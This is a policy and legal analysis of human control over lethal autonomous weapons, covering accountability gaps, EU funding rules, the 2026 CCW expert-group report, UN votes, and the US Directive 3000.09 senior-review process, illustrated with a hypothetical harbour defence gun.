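Another argument for human control starts from responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He considered three candidates for a weapon that chooses its own targets:

- The programmers may have warned the army of the weapon's limits, and they cannot foresee everything a learning system will do.
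- The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical. He compared it to using child soldiers, who act independently enough that adults do not fully control them but who cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

His argument concerns machines with a high degree of independence. It applies less strongly to the harbour gun, which responds to a target profile that people wrote and tested. It is also an argument about the ethics of war, so it can't establish that anything is unlawful unless it is combined with legal rules.

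Command responsibility seems to be the obvious candidate for a law that requires human control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control, on three conditions. The crimes must have resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. It must also be true that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

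Suppose the gun fires through a ferry because the officer in charge never checked the timetable. Article 28 does not apply, because the gun is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The court tries only natural persons, and most war crimes require intent and knowledge. The officer may not have committed a crime either, since launching a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knows it will cause clearly excessive harm, and this officer was only careless. The "should have known" standard can therefore be used to convict a commander who ignored signs that soldiers were about to commit a massacre, but not one who ignored signs that a gun was about to misfire.

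That gap existed before autonomous weapons. An artillery officer who shells a village after misreading a map may also escape the International Criminal Court. A national court martial may still convict either officer of negligence or dereliction of duty. Autonomy could make the gap matter more, because one careless activation might lead to many strikes that nobody knowingly chose.

State responsibility covers some cases that criminal law does not. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A claimant need not prove that any individual committed a crime but must still show a violation, so a genuine malfunction after careful testing and proper precautions may leave no one liable. Victims also often have no court where they can sue a foreign state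 for its conduct in war.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that whoever launches the weapon is responsible for what it does. Schmitt takes this view, and the ICRC insists that people remain accountable for the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out. The reply is convincing when the launcher could foresee the kind of harm that followed, or used a weapon known to be unpredictable. It is less convincing when the army had assured the officer that the weapon was reliable and it failed in a way no one had anticipated. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Geneva talks, told Reuters that some states want new rules to close such accountability gaps, since IHL places duties on states and individuals but not on machines (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

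Responsibility therefore supports the same modest requirement as the rules on attacks. People must understand a weapon well enough to answer for it.

### European conditions on defence money

Binding rules about control over weapons are older than computers. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The rule treats loss of human control as a danger in itself, though it covers only one kind of naval mine.

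The modern wording appears in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697*, which set up the European Defence Fund with €9.453 billion for collaborative defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. In *The European Defence Fund*, a paper published by the campaign group Article 36, Turek (2024) calls the regulation the first legally binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

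The first paragraph of Article 10(6) makes projects ineligible if they involve products or technologies that international law prohibits. The second excludes work to develop any lethal autonomous weapon "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions", but only "when carrying out strikes against humans". Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

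Each part of that wording narrows the exclusion. Because of the word "possibility", a weapon qualifies for funding if people could control its decisions, even if the navy that buys it never uses that control. Because of the phrase "strikes against humans", the exclusion doesn't cover a gun built to shoot down drones, and it is uncertain whether an attack on a crewed vehicle counts as a strike against the people inside. None of the regulation's 24 definitions covers "meaningful human control". The regulation defines "control" only in the corporate sense, as the ability to exercise a decisive influence over a legal entity.

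The European Parliament had sought a similar exclusion earlier and failed. Teffer reported in *'Killer robot' projects eligible for EU defence fund* that Parliament's negotiators gave up a proposed bar on funding controversial new weapons in 2018 to reach agreement on a €500 million defence programme. Three years later, the larger fund did include such an exclusion.

The *EDIP Regulation* (2025), adopted in December 2025 as *Regulation (EU) 2025/2643*, established the EU's next defence programme, the European Defence Industry Programme, which supports joint purchasing and the expansion of arms production. Article 10(2)(b) drops the phrase "meaningful human control" and excludes lethal autonomous systems that "operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control", as well as any that cannot be used lawfully under IHL.

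| | European Defence Fund | European Defence Industry Programme |
|---|---|---|
| What disqualifies a project | No possibility of meaningful human control over selection and engagement | Operation outside a responsible human chain of command and control, or inability to comply with IHL |
| Targets covered | Humans | Any |
| Stated exception | Early warning and defensive countermeasures | None |
| Activities funded | Research and development | Mainly joint procurement and industrial production |
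| Funding period | 2021–2027 | 2025–2027 |

The newer clause covers more kinds of weapon and applies an easier test. The Defence Fund could not pay to develop a version of the harbour gun that fires at raiders coming ashore and has no mode in which an operator can choose or veto targets. The later programme might pay to produce it if an accountable officer switches the gun on under orders and the navy can use it lawfully somewhere. The first condition is easy to meet because almost any weapon used by a disciplined force operates inside a chain of command.

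Both regulations list autonomous weapons separately from products that international law already prohibits. This could suggest that lawmakers did not think existing law prohibited them. The evidence is weak, because the 2025 clause also names systems that cannot comply with IHL, and lawmakers often repeat a prohibition to be safe.

In practice, both clauses restrict only what EU money can pay for. Applicants to the Defence Fund assess the ethics of their own proposals. The European Commission then screens the proposals with help from independent experts and must reject any that are not ethically acceptable. A member state can still develop the same weapon with its national budget, buy it abroad or export it under its own rules. The fund ends in 2027, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) would repeal the regulation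 behind it. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) set out the governments' partial negotiating position in June 2026. Unless the final law has an exclusion of its own, the phrase will disappear from the EU's defence research funding when the current fund ends.

### Human decisions about nuclear weapons

The United States Congress has passed a narrow provision on human involvement in nuclear use. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 states that US policy is that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it names include the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

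This section of the statute states a policy. It does not prohibit any particular system, cut off funding or create a penalty. The principle of positive human action also applies to carrying out a decision the President has already made. Early-warning software that falsely reported an incoming attack could therefore lead the President to a catastrophic decision without violating that principle. The section also does not cover conventional autonomous weapons.

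In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader political pledge to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would cover a system that processes warning data. According to SIPRI (2025), talks between the United States and China in 2024 led to an agreement emphasising human control over nuclear command, control and communications. But the two presidents' statement that November affirmed human control only over the decision to use the weapons. Neither pledge is a treaty or provides for inspection, and Russia joined neither.

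Requiring human control is easier to justify for nuclear weapons than for air defence. A head of state makes very few launch decisions, and a mistaken launch would be so destructive that even a state that trusts its machines has good reason to insist that a human decide. A gun crew facing ten drones in 50 seconds has much less time for each decision, and a single wrong shot would do much less damage.

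### The military exclusions in AI law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* explains that the EU chose binding rules where many regulators had relied on ethics guidelines. The act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control, but Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

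Finabel (2026), a paper from a European centre for cooperation between armies, gives the official reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI and the use of lethal force. The act thus defers to a body of law that has no express rule on human control of weapons. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Parliament has called for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons. That call does not bind governments.

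The exclusion depends on the word "exclusively". If the port authority also used the harbour gun's classifier to monitor fishing boats, the act could apply to that civilian use but still not to the gun. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, published in Tech Policy Press, warns that systems developed under secretive military conditions could enter civilian life without having met the act's standards on transparency and fundamental rights.

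The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a broader exclusion. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities are consistent with international law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely and does not repeat that condition. A government could therefore ratify the convention and meet all its obligations while fielding a weapon that is illegal according to Cottier's report, which was written for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly.

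## What have states agreed at the United Nations?

States have agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a non-binding set of measures for controlling them, and two more years of work on an international instrument. They have not decided whether that instrument will be a treaty. States negotiated most of this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 parties can block a decision, so the texts contain only what the most reluctant governments would accept.

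### From guiding principles to a draft

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first took up the subject in 2013, when they gave their chair a mandate to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The formal expert group began work in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. *Human Responsibility Retained*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, highlights the principles that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people cannot delegate responsibility for complying with it to machines. Governments with very different policies could accept the guiding principles because they do not specify what a person must know or do before a weapon fires.

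The group's 2023 report was more practical. It concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and that they should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

Later that year the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group had to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both agree to the task. The group met for 30 days over the three years. It worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of discussion.

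### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 begins, in Box I, with a working "characterisation" of lethal autonomous weapons that states may still modify. It describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon that destroys only objects still counts, so the word "lethal" does not exclude the harbour gun, which shoots at unmanned drones.

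Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that a few observers feared the return of the word "identify" to the draft would narrow the characterisation. A state could argue, for example, that a weapon does not identify targets if an operator has supplied the target profile. The draft's clarification about operators who set target parameters addresses that argument, but these observers thought it inadequate.

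Box III contains the prohibitions and the measures for human control. Its sixth paragraph says context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The seventh lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it.

| Subject | Measure in the December draft | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and ethical considerations receive due regard | The human assesses the effects of the machine's selections and need not approve each one |
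| Scale of the operation | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of autonomous engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects | There is no maximum for any of them |
| Mission parameters | The system cannot significantly modify them without human intervention, including through real-time learning | "Significantly" has no threshold |
| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself | A timer could take the place of a stop control |
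| Perimeter | The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and against military objects | A civilian vehicle in temporary military use might count as a military object |

Because the deactivation measure is worded with "and/or", a loitering munition that has lost its radio link could satisfy it by falling into the sea after an hour. The weapon would still fail Sharkey's test, because nobody could have called off an attack in the meantime.

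The measure on mission parameters matters most for weapons that learn. If an officer restricts the harbour gun to one sector until dawn, the gun is not allowed to extend the sector or the hours by itself. The draft doesn't define "mission parameters", so it is less clear whether the gun could lower the confidence its classifier needs before it fires, say from 95 to 90 per cent. An engineer might call that tuning, but it would change what the gun shoots at.

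The draft also used "should" for legal reviews, testing and training. Acheson reported that some participants told the chair these ought to be obligations. Others objected to a paragraph under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair had taken this exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions. One participant replied that the chair had left out the reporting and transparency duties that the treaty attaches to it.

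### What changed before adoption

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because the chair had "stopped the clock", a practice that lets diplomats keep negotiating past a deadline. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The text had been getting shorter for days. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Switzerland called the shortened version the minimum basis for moving forward. A few delegations then secured further cuts, but Switzerland still joined the consensus.

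Human Rights Watch says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened widely supported provisions. It reports that the final version removed references to design and development. The December draft had said that states must take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing weapons as well as when using them. Without those references, a navy that buys the harbour gun with no stop control may not depart from the text until it switches the gun on, when the defect is expensive to correct. Weapons reviews fill part of the gap, because they normally take place before a weapon enters service.

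The report also refers only to IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. This leaves out human rights law, which matters most in policing. The report also drops the reference to ethics, so an officer can satisfy the text by meeting the legal requirements alone. Opponents of weapons that target people therefore have one less basis for arguing that such weapons are wrong even when a particular strike would be lawful.

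The other terms to go were predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Acheson had noted complaints that agreed language on the first three was missing from the December draft. All four were in the draft of July 2026, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows. The ICRC wanted to keep them because they help to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard such terms as agreed concepts of IHL, and he tried to save them by explaining them more fully. Each does a different job:

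- Predictability concerns whether people can foresee what the weapon will do in given conditions.
- Reliability concerns how consistently it works as its designers intended.
- Traceability concerns whether investigators can reconstruct the data, commands and decisions behind a strike.
- Explainability concerns whether people can work out why the system produced a particular output.

On the ICRC's reading, IHL still requires commanders to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, but testers no longer have an agreed standard for the weapon itself. If the harbour gun shot down a survey drone, the navy would have had no specific reason under the text to keep the sensor record showing whether the classifier or the operator made the mistake. Explainability would have been the hardest property to achieve, since engineers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular output. Removing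 it makes the text easier to accept for states that want machine learning in their weapons.

Delegates' statements show that "control and human judgement" has also replaced "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Because "human" now describes only the judgement, a government could argue that software may exercise the control as long as a person exercises the judgement. That is an inference from grammar, and Human Rights Watch still reads the report as affirming that compliance with the law requires human control. But Italy's delegate said a few days later that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which could also allow control through settings chosen in advance. Removing "context-appropriate" took away a phrase that states could cite to justify less control in an emergency and critics could cite to demand more near an inhabited farm.

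The characterisation remained, with refinements. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record before the final session that the group understood it to depend on what a weapon is capable of doing, whatever its purpose or primary function. He also distinguished between a particular formation of targets chosen by personnel and a category of targets within which the system makes its own choices. US policy draws almost the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. On the chair's reading, the harbour gun would probably fall within the characterisation even on a night when its operator selects every drone, because it is capable of selecting them itself.

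It is less certain how much of the measure on mission parameters remains. Hours before adoption, Türkiye said it understood one paragraph to permit autonomous functions within human-authorised parameters. France later listed limits on a system's ability to change its own parameters among the points that were missing or needed more discussion. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

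Türkiye consented to the text but regarded every "must" in it as a restatement of obligations that each state already had. It also denied that "control and human judgement" created a new legal standard or required constant direct control. The report recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements without prejudice to later discussions. A second commentary from the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing IHL. The main exception is the characterisation, since states had argued for a decade without agreeing on one.

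### Where governments stand on a treaty

Governments set out their positions at a preparatory meeting the following week, in statements that the United Nations transcribed automatically. The transcripts show finer differences between states than press reports that divide them into supporters and opponents.

The United States neither endorsed nor ruled out a treaty. Its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The delegate also wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practice. These requests suggest a government that would rather clarify existing law than add to it. Earlier commentary from the Lieber Institute records that the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as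 "meaningful human control". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the Swiss broadcaster RTS counted the United States among the opponents of a binding agreement in November.

Russia, which sees no convincing case for new restrictions, wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm in war. That may be true for some uses, but it doesn't justify leaving less accurate weapons unregulated.

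China's short statement supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to all parties. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons, which it described by five features, including the impossibility of terminating them and the ability to evolve through learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be prohibited, the ban would cover very few weapons, and a stop control would be enough to exempt the harbour gun.

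Israel abstained on the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025. Neither vote was on a treaty, and Israel's reasons are harder to establish than its votes. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) groups Israel with the United States and Russia as opponents of regulation.

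The United Kingdom warmly welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that could command broad support and draw on legal, military and technical expertise. It did not call for a treaty. France went further, saying the mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but it offered to compromise because views differed. France supports a "double approach", under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France, Germany and five other European states proposed this approach in 2022, including a ban on weapons that operate completely outside both human control and a responsible chain of command. Panama's delegate mentioned a joint paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore on options for the next stage.

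Austria, Panama, South Africa and Switzerland wanted negotiations. Austria argued that another round of deliberation would settle none of the open questions, and that without common rules each state would develop its own interpretation of the law. Switzerland sought a binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding and political commitments. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself. India preferred more time for deliberation, and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research.

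The ICRC also wants a treaty, and one that goes beyond existing IHL. In August it asked for negotiations in 2027 and proposed two additions to the draft. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC sees a significant risk that these weapons would carry out unlawful strikes in almost any realistic combat, and fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

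The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, which are unlikely to have become civilian objects by the time the weapon strikes. This limit would not affect most existing air defences, because the missiles and attack drones they shoot down are military by nature. It would restrict weapons that hunt vehicles more, and agreement on those will probably be harder.

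Estimates of support for a treaty depend on what counts as support. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Africanews reported that around 100 countries backed the weaker position that weapons with little or no human oversight need regulation. Of the 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW, which is a majority of its parties but not enough to adopt a protocol there.

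### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few states can't block a resolution, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons do not bind governments. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved the first such resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Russia and India among the states that voted against it, and China, Israel and Türkiye among those that abstained. Russia complained that the text would undermine the expert group in Geneva.

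The full Assembly adopted another resolution in 2024 with 166 votes in favour, the United Nations reported. The following year's vote was 164 in favour and 6 against, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026 the First Committee approved a further text with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

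Support for the resolutions has hardly changed in four years, but their requests have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Voting in favour does not commit a state to joining a treaty, and more than twice as many states voted for the 2026 resolution as Human Rights Watch had counted in favour of negotiations a month earlier.

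In December 2025 the Assembly also voted 167 to 5 to call for informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI more broadly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five opponents. On the same day, 118 states supported a resolution demanding human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although they had made a similar pledge in 2022.

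### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty saw the seventh as their best opportunity. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

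Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak reports that it was replaced with "develop", while CursDeGuvernare's *Reglementarea folosirii „roboților ucigași”, amânată la ONU*, a Romanian report based on news agencies, says "elaborate". Nakamitsu also used "elaborate". The Romanian report adds that the parties decided to adopt international rules within two years. Anews describes a more modest mandate, under which the group will produce a text and a recommendation that the parties may still reject.

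The change of verb to "negotiate" matters politically because a government that agrees to negotiate will find it harder to deny later that the aim was a treaty. Its practical effect may be limited. In 2007 the CCW's parties gave an expert group a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, but the talks ended four years later without a protocol. The consensus rule is a greater obstacle than the wording of the mandate. Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings in November, and procedural disputes prevented the conference from conducting any review of how states implement the convention.

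Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that favour negotiations are enough to call one. If the conference followed the convention's usual practice, though, it would need consensus to adopt a protocol.

States could instead negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW. Some observers and former military officials recommended this after the conference, according to CursDeGuvernare. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. South Africa, which wants a treaty, and India and South Korea, which stress consensus, warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty could be stricter and come sooner, but it would probably not bind the states with the most advanced autonomous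 weapons.

### Political declarations on military AI

Governments have also made non-binding commitments on military AI in general. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. The summit issued a general "Call to Action", and the Netherlands used it to launch a commission, GC REAIM, which published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, issued a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. At the Hague summit, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states commit to conducting legal reviews, training personnel to avoid automation bias, testing systems throughout their lives and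 being able to deactivate those that behave in unintended ways. The declaration places military AI within a responsible human chain of command but does not require a person to control each use of force. The first version, from February 2023, also included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped it from the revised version that November.

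## What do national defence policies require?

American policy allows a weapon to select and engage targets without a person approving each one, if senior officials have approved the weapon or its use is exempt. Britain asks for human involvement that suits the context, while France and China object only to narrowly defined kinds of autonomous weapon. Suppliers can add limits by contract, and in 2026 a dispute over one such limit reached the American courts.

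### What Directive 3000.09 does and doesn't prohibit

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people often describe it in those terms. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the CNAS account of human control, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when the current text came out. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had made the same point about the 2012 edition and added that it did not require a human in the loop.

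The directive requires developers to design every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets up a special review by senior officials for the autonomous weapons the Pentagon considers riskiest.

### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense requires senior approval for any autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use falls into one of four groups:

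- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation, or a vehicle or vessel with people on board, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only materiel (equipment) as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or unmanned vessels, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a radio jammer might.

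The second group covers most existing air defences. The directive doesn't discuss anything quite like the harbour gun, but its wording suggests these results:

| Intended use of the harbour gun | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at drones the operator has marked, and has no other mode | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Selects drones in a mass attack on a staffed port while an operator watches | No | It is supervised local defence against materiel |
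| Does the same with nobody at the console | Yes | The exemption requires an operator's supervision |
| Selects raiders wading ashore | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Goes to sea on a patrol boat to hunt for drone-launching vessels | Yes | It is searching for targets, not defending the port |

An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and officials must record why they consider it exempt. Commanders in the field need senior approval to use or modify it in ways the exemption doesn't cover. If the harbour gun had entered service under the second exemption, an officer who left it firing with nobody at the console would break the directive, even if every shot was lawful.

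### Who signs, and what they must see

Requests for review go to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. A working group of government officials and serving officers, including lawyers, testers and AI specialists, examines the weapon and supports the three officials who decide. All three must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

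The first review looks mainly at designs and plans, and the second at results.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | The working system, its interface and the crew's training have demonstrated it |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the probability and consequences | Protective measures are in place, and staff monitor for changes that could cause failures |
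| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| AI | Plans exist for following the department's ethical principles | Actual use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

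At the first stage, the officials also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The weapon itself therefore helps enforce its operating envelope, as when a drone the harbour gun is chasing leaves its sector and the gun has to break off or consult its operator.

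The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, since safety alone would favour a weapon that never fired. The reviewers must therefore decide how many wrongly targeted survey drones would be too many. The research chief must oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive does not set their values.

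A new version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those approved. Replacing the harbour gun's classifier with one that recognises people would clearly require new reviews. Retraining the existing classifier on another thousand pictures of gulls probably would not, although it could still change what the gun shoots at.

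Any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review for urgent military need. The one-sentence waiver provision sets no time limit and does not define urgent need. A waiver removes the senior review but not the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgment.

### How well the procedure works

Outsiders have little evidence about how strictly officials apply the review, and cannot tell whether officials have stopped dangerous weapons or approved everything put before them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Tan reads American policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. He adds that no report contradicts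 this, but that the Pentagon has not directly confirmed it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The criticism is partly about the policy's aim, because a review procedure can filter out unreliable weapons but does not address objections to a reliable machine selecting human targets.

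Recent evidence suggests that Pentagon projects do not always follow related guidance, the department's tenets for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The projects included weapons and other tools. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. By February, the office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

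The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that is not a formal instruction. The answer on monitoring still matters because the directive requires a monitoring regime for the second approval. If project teams don't plan for one, reviewers will have to either delay fielding or accept a promise that monitoring will be added later.

### The update ordered in June 2026

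The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year afterwards. The January 2023 edition still appears to be the latest publicly known, although the Pentagon could have completed a newer one without releasing it.

The memorandum gives only a general indication of what the new edition should say. It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and ensure that they are reliable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervised gun with a stop control meets that definition. A drone that nobody can contact after launch might not, because it is unclear whether "corrective action"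 means calling off the attack or merely fixing the software before the next one. The memorandum doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep that standard, tighten it or drop it.

A week later, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the timetable in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He was concerned that hasty changes would weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident on an ally's territory, hoping the ally would then restrict American access to its bases. This gives the Pentagon a military reason for careful review, in addition to the humanitarian one.

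Others want the update to clarify the directive's categories. Tan describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a "specific target group", so the swarm is semi-autonomous when it leaves. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for tanks that seem to belong to the original group, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets. This ambiguity leaves a gap in the first exemption, because a developer who calls the swarm semi-autonomous avoids the senior review.

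CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the broader change of treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. At present, if a planning program chose a target and passed it to a missile whose operator approved the target within seconds, the missile would count as semi-autonomous even though software had done most of the selecting.

The Pentagon has also shortened legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September says lawyers should finish these reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An American harbour gun under constant supervision could therefore enter service without a senior review and after a legal review of 10 days or less.

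### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Doctrine tells commanders how to plan and fight, while the directive governs what the department may build and field. The joint targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so the public knows it mainly through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor, and states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

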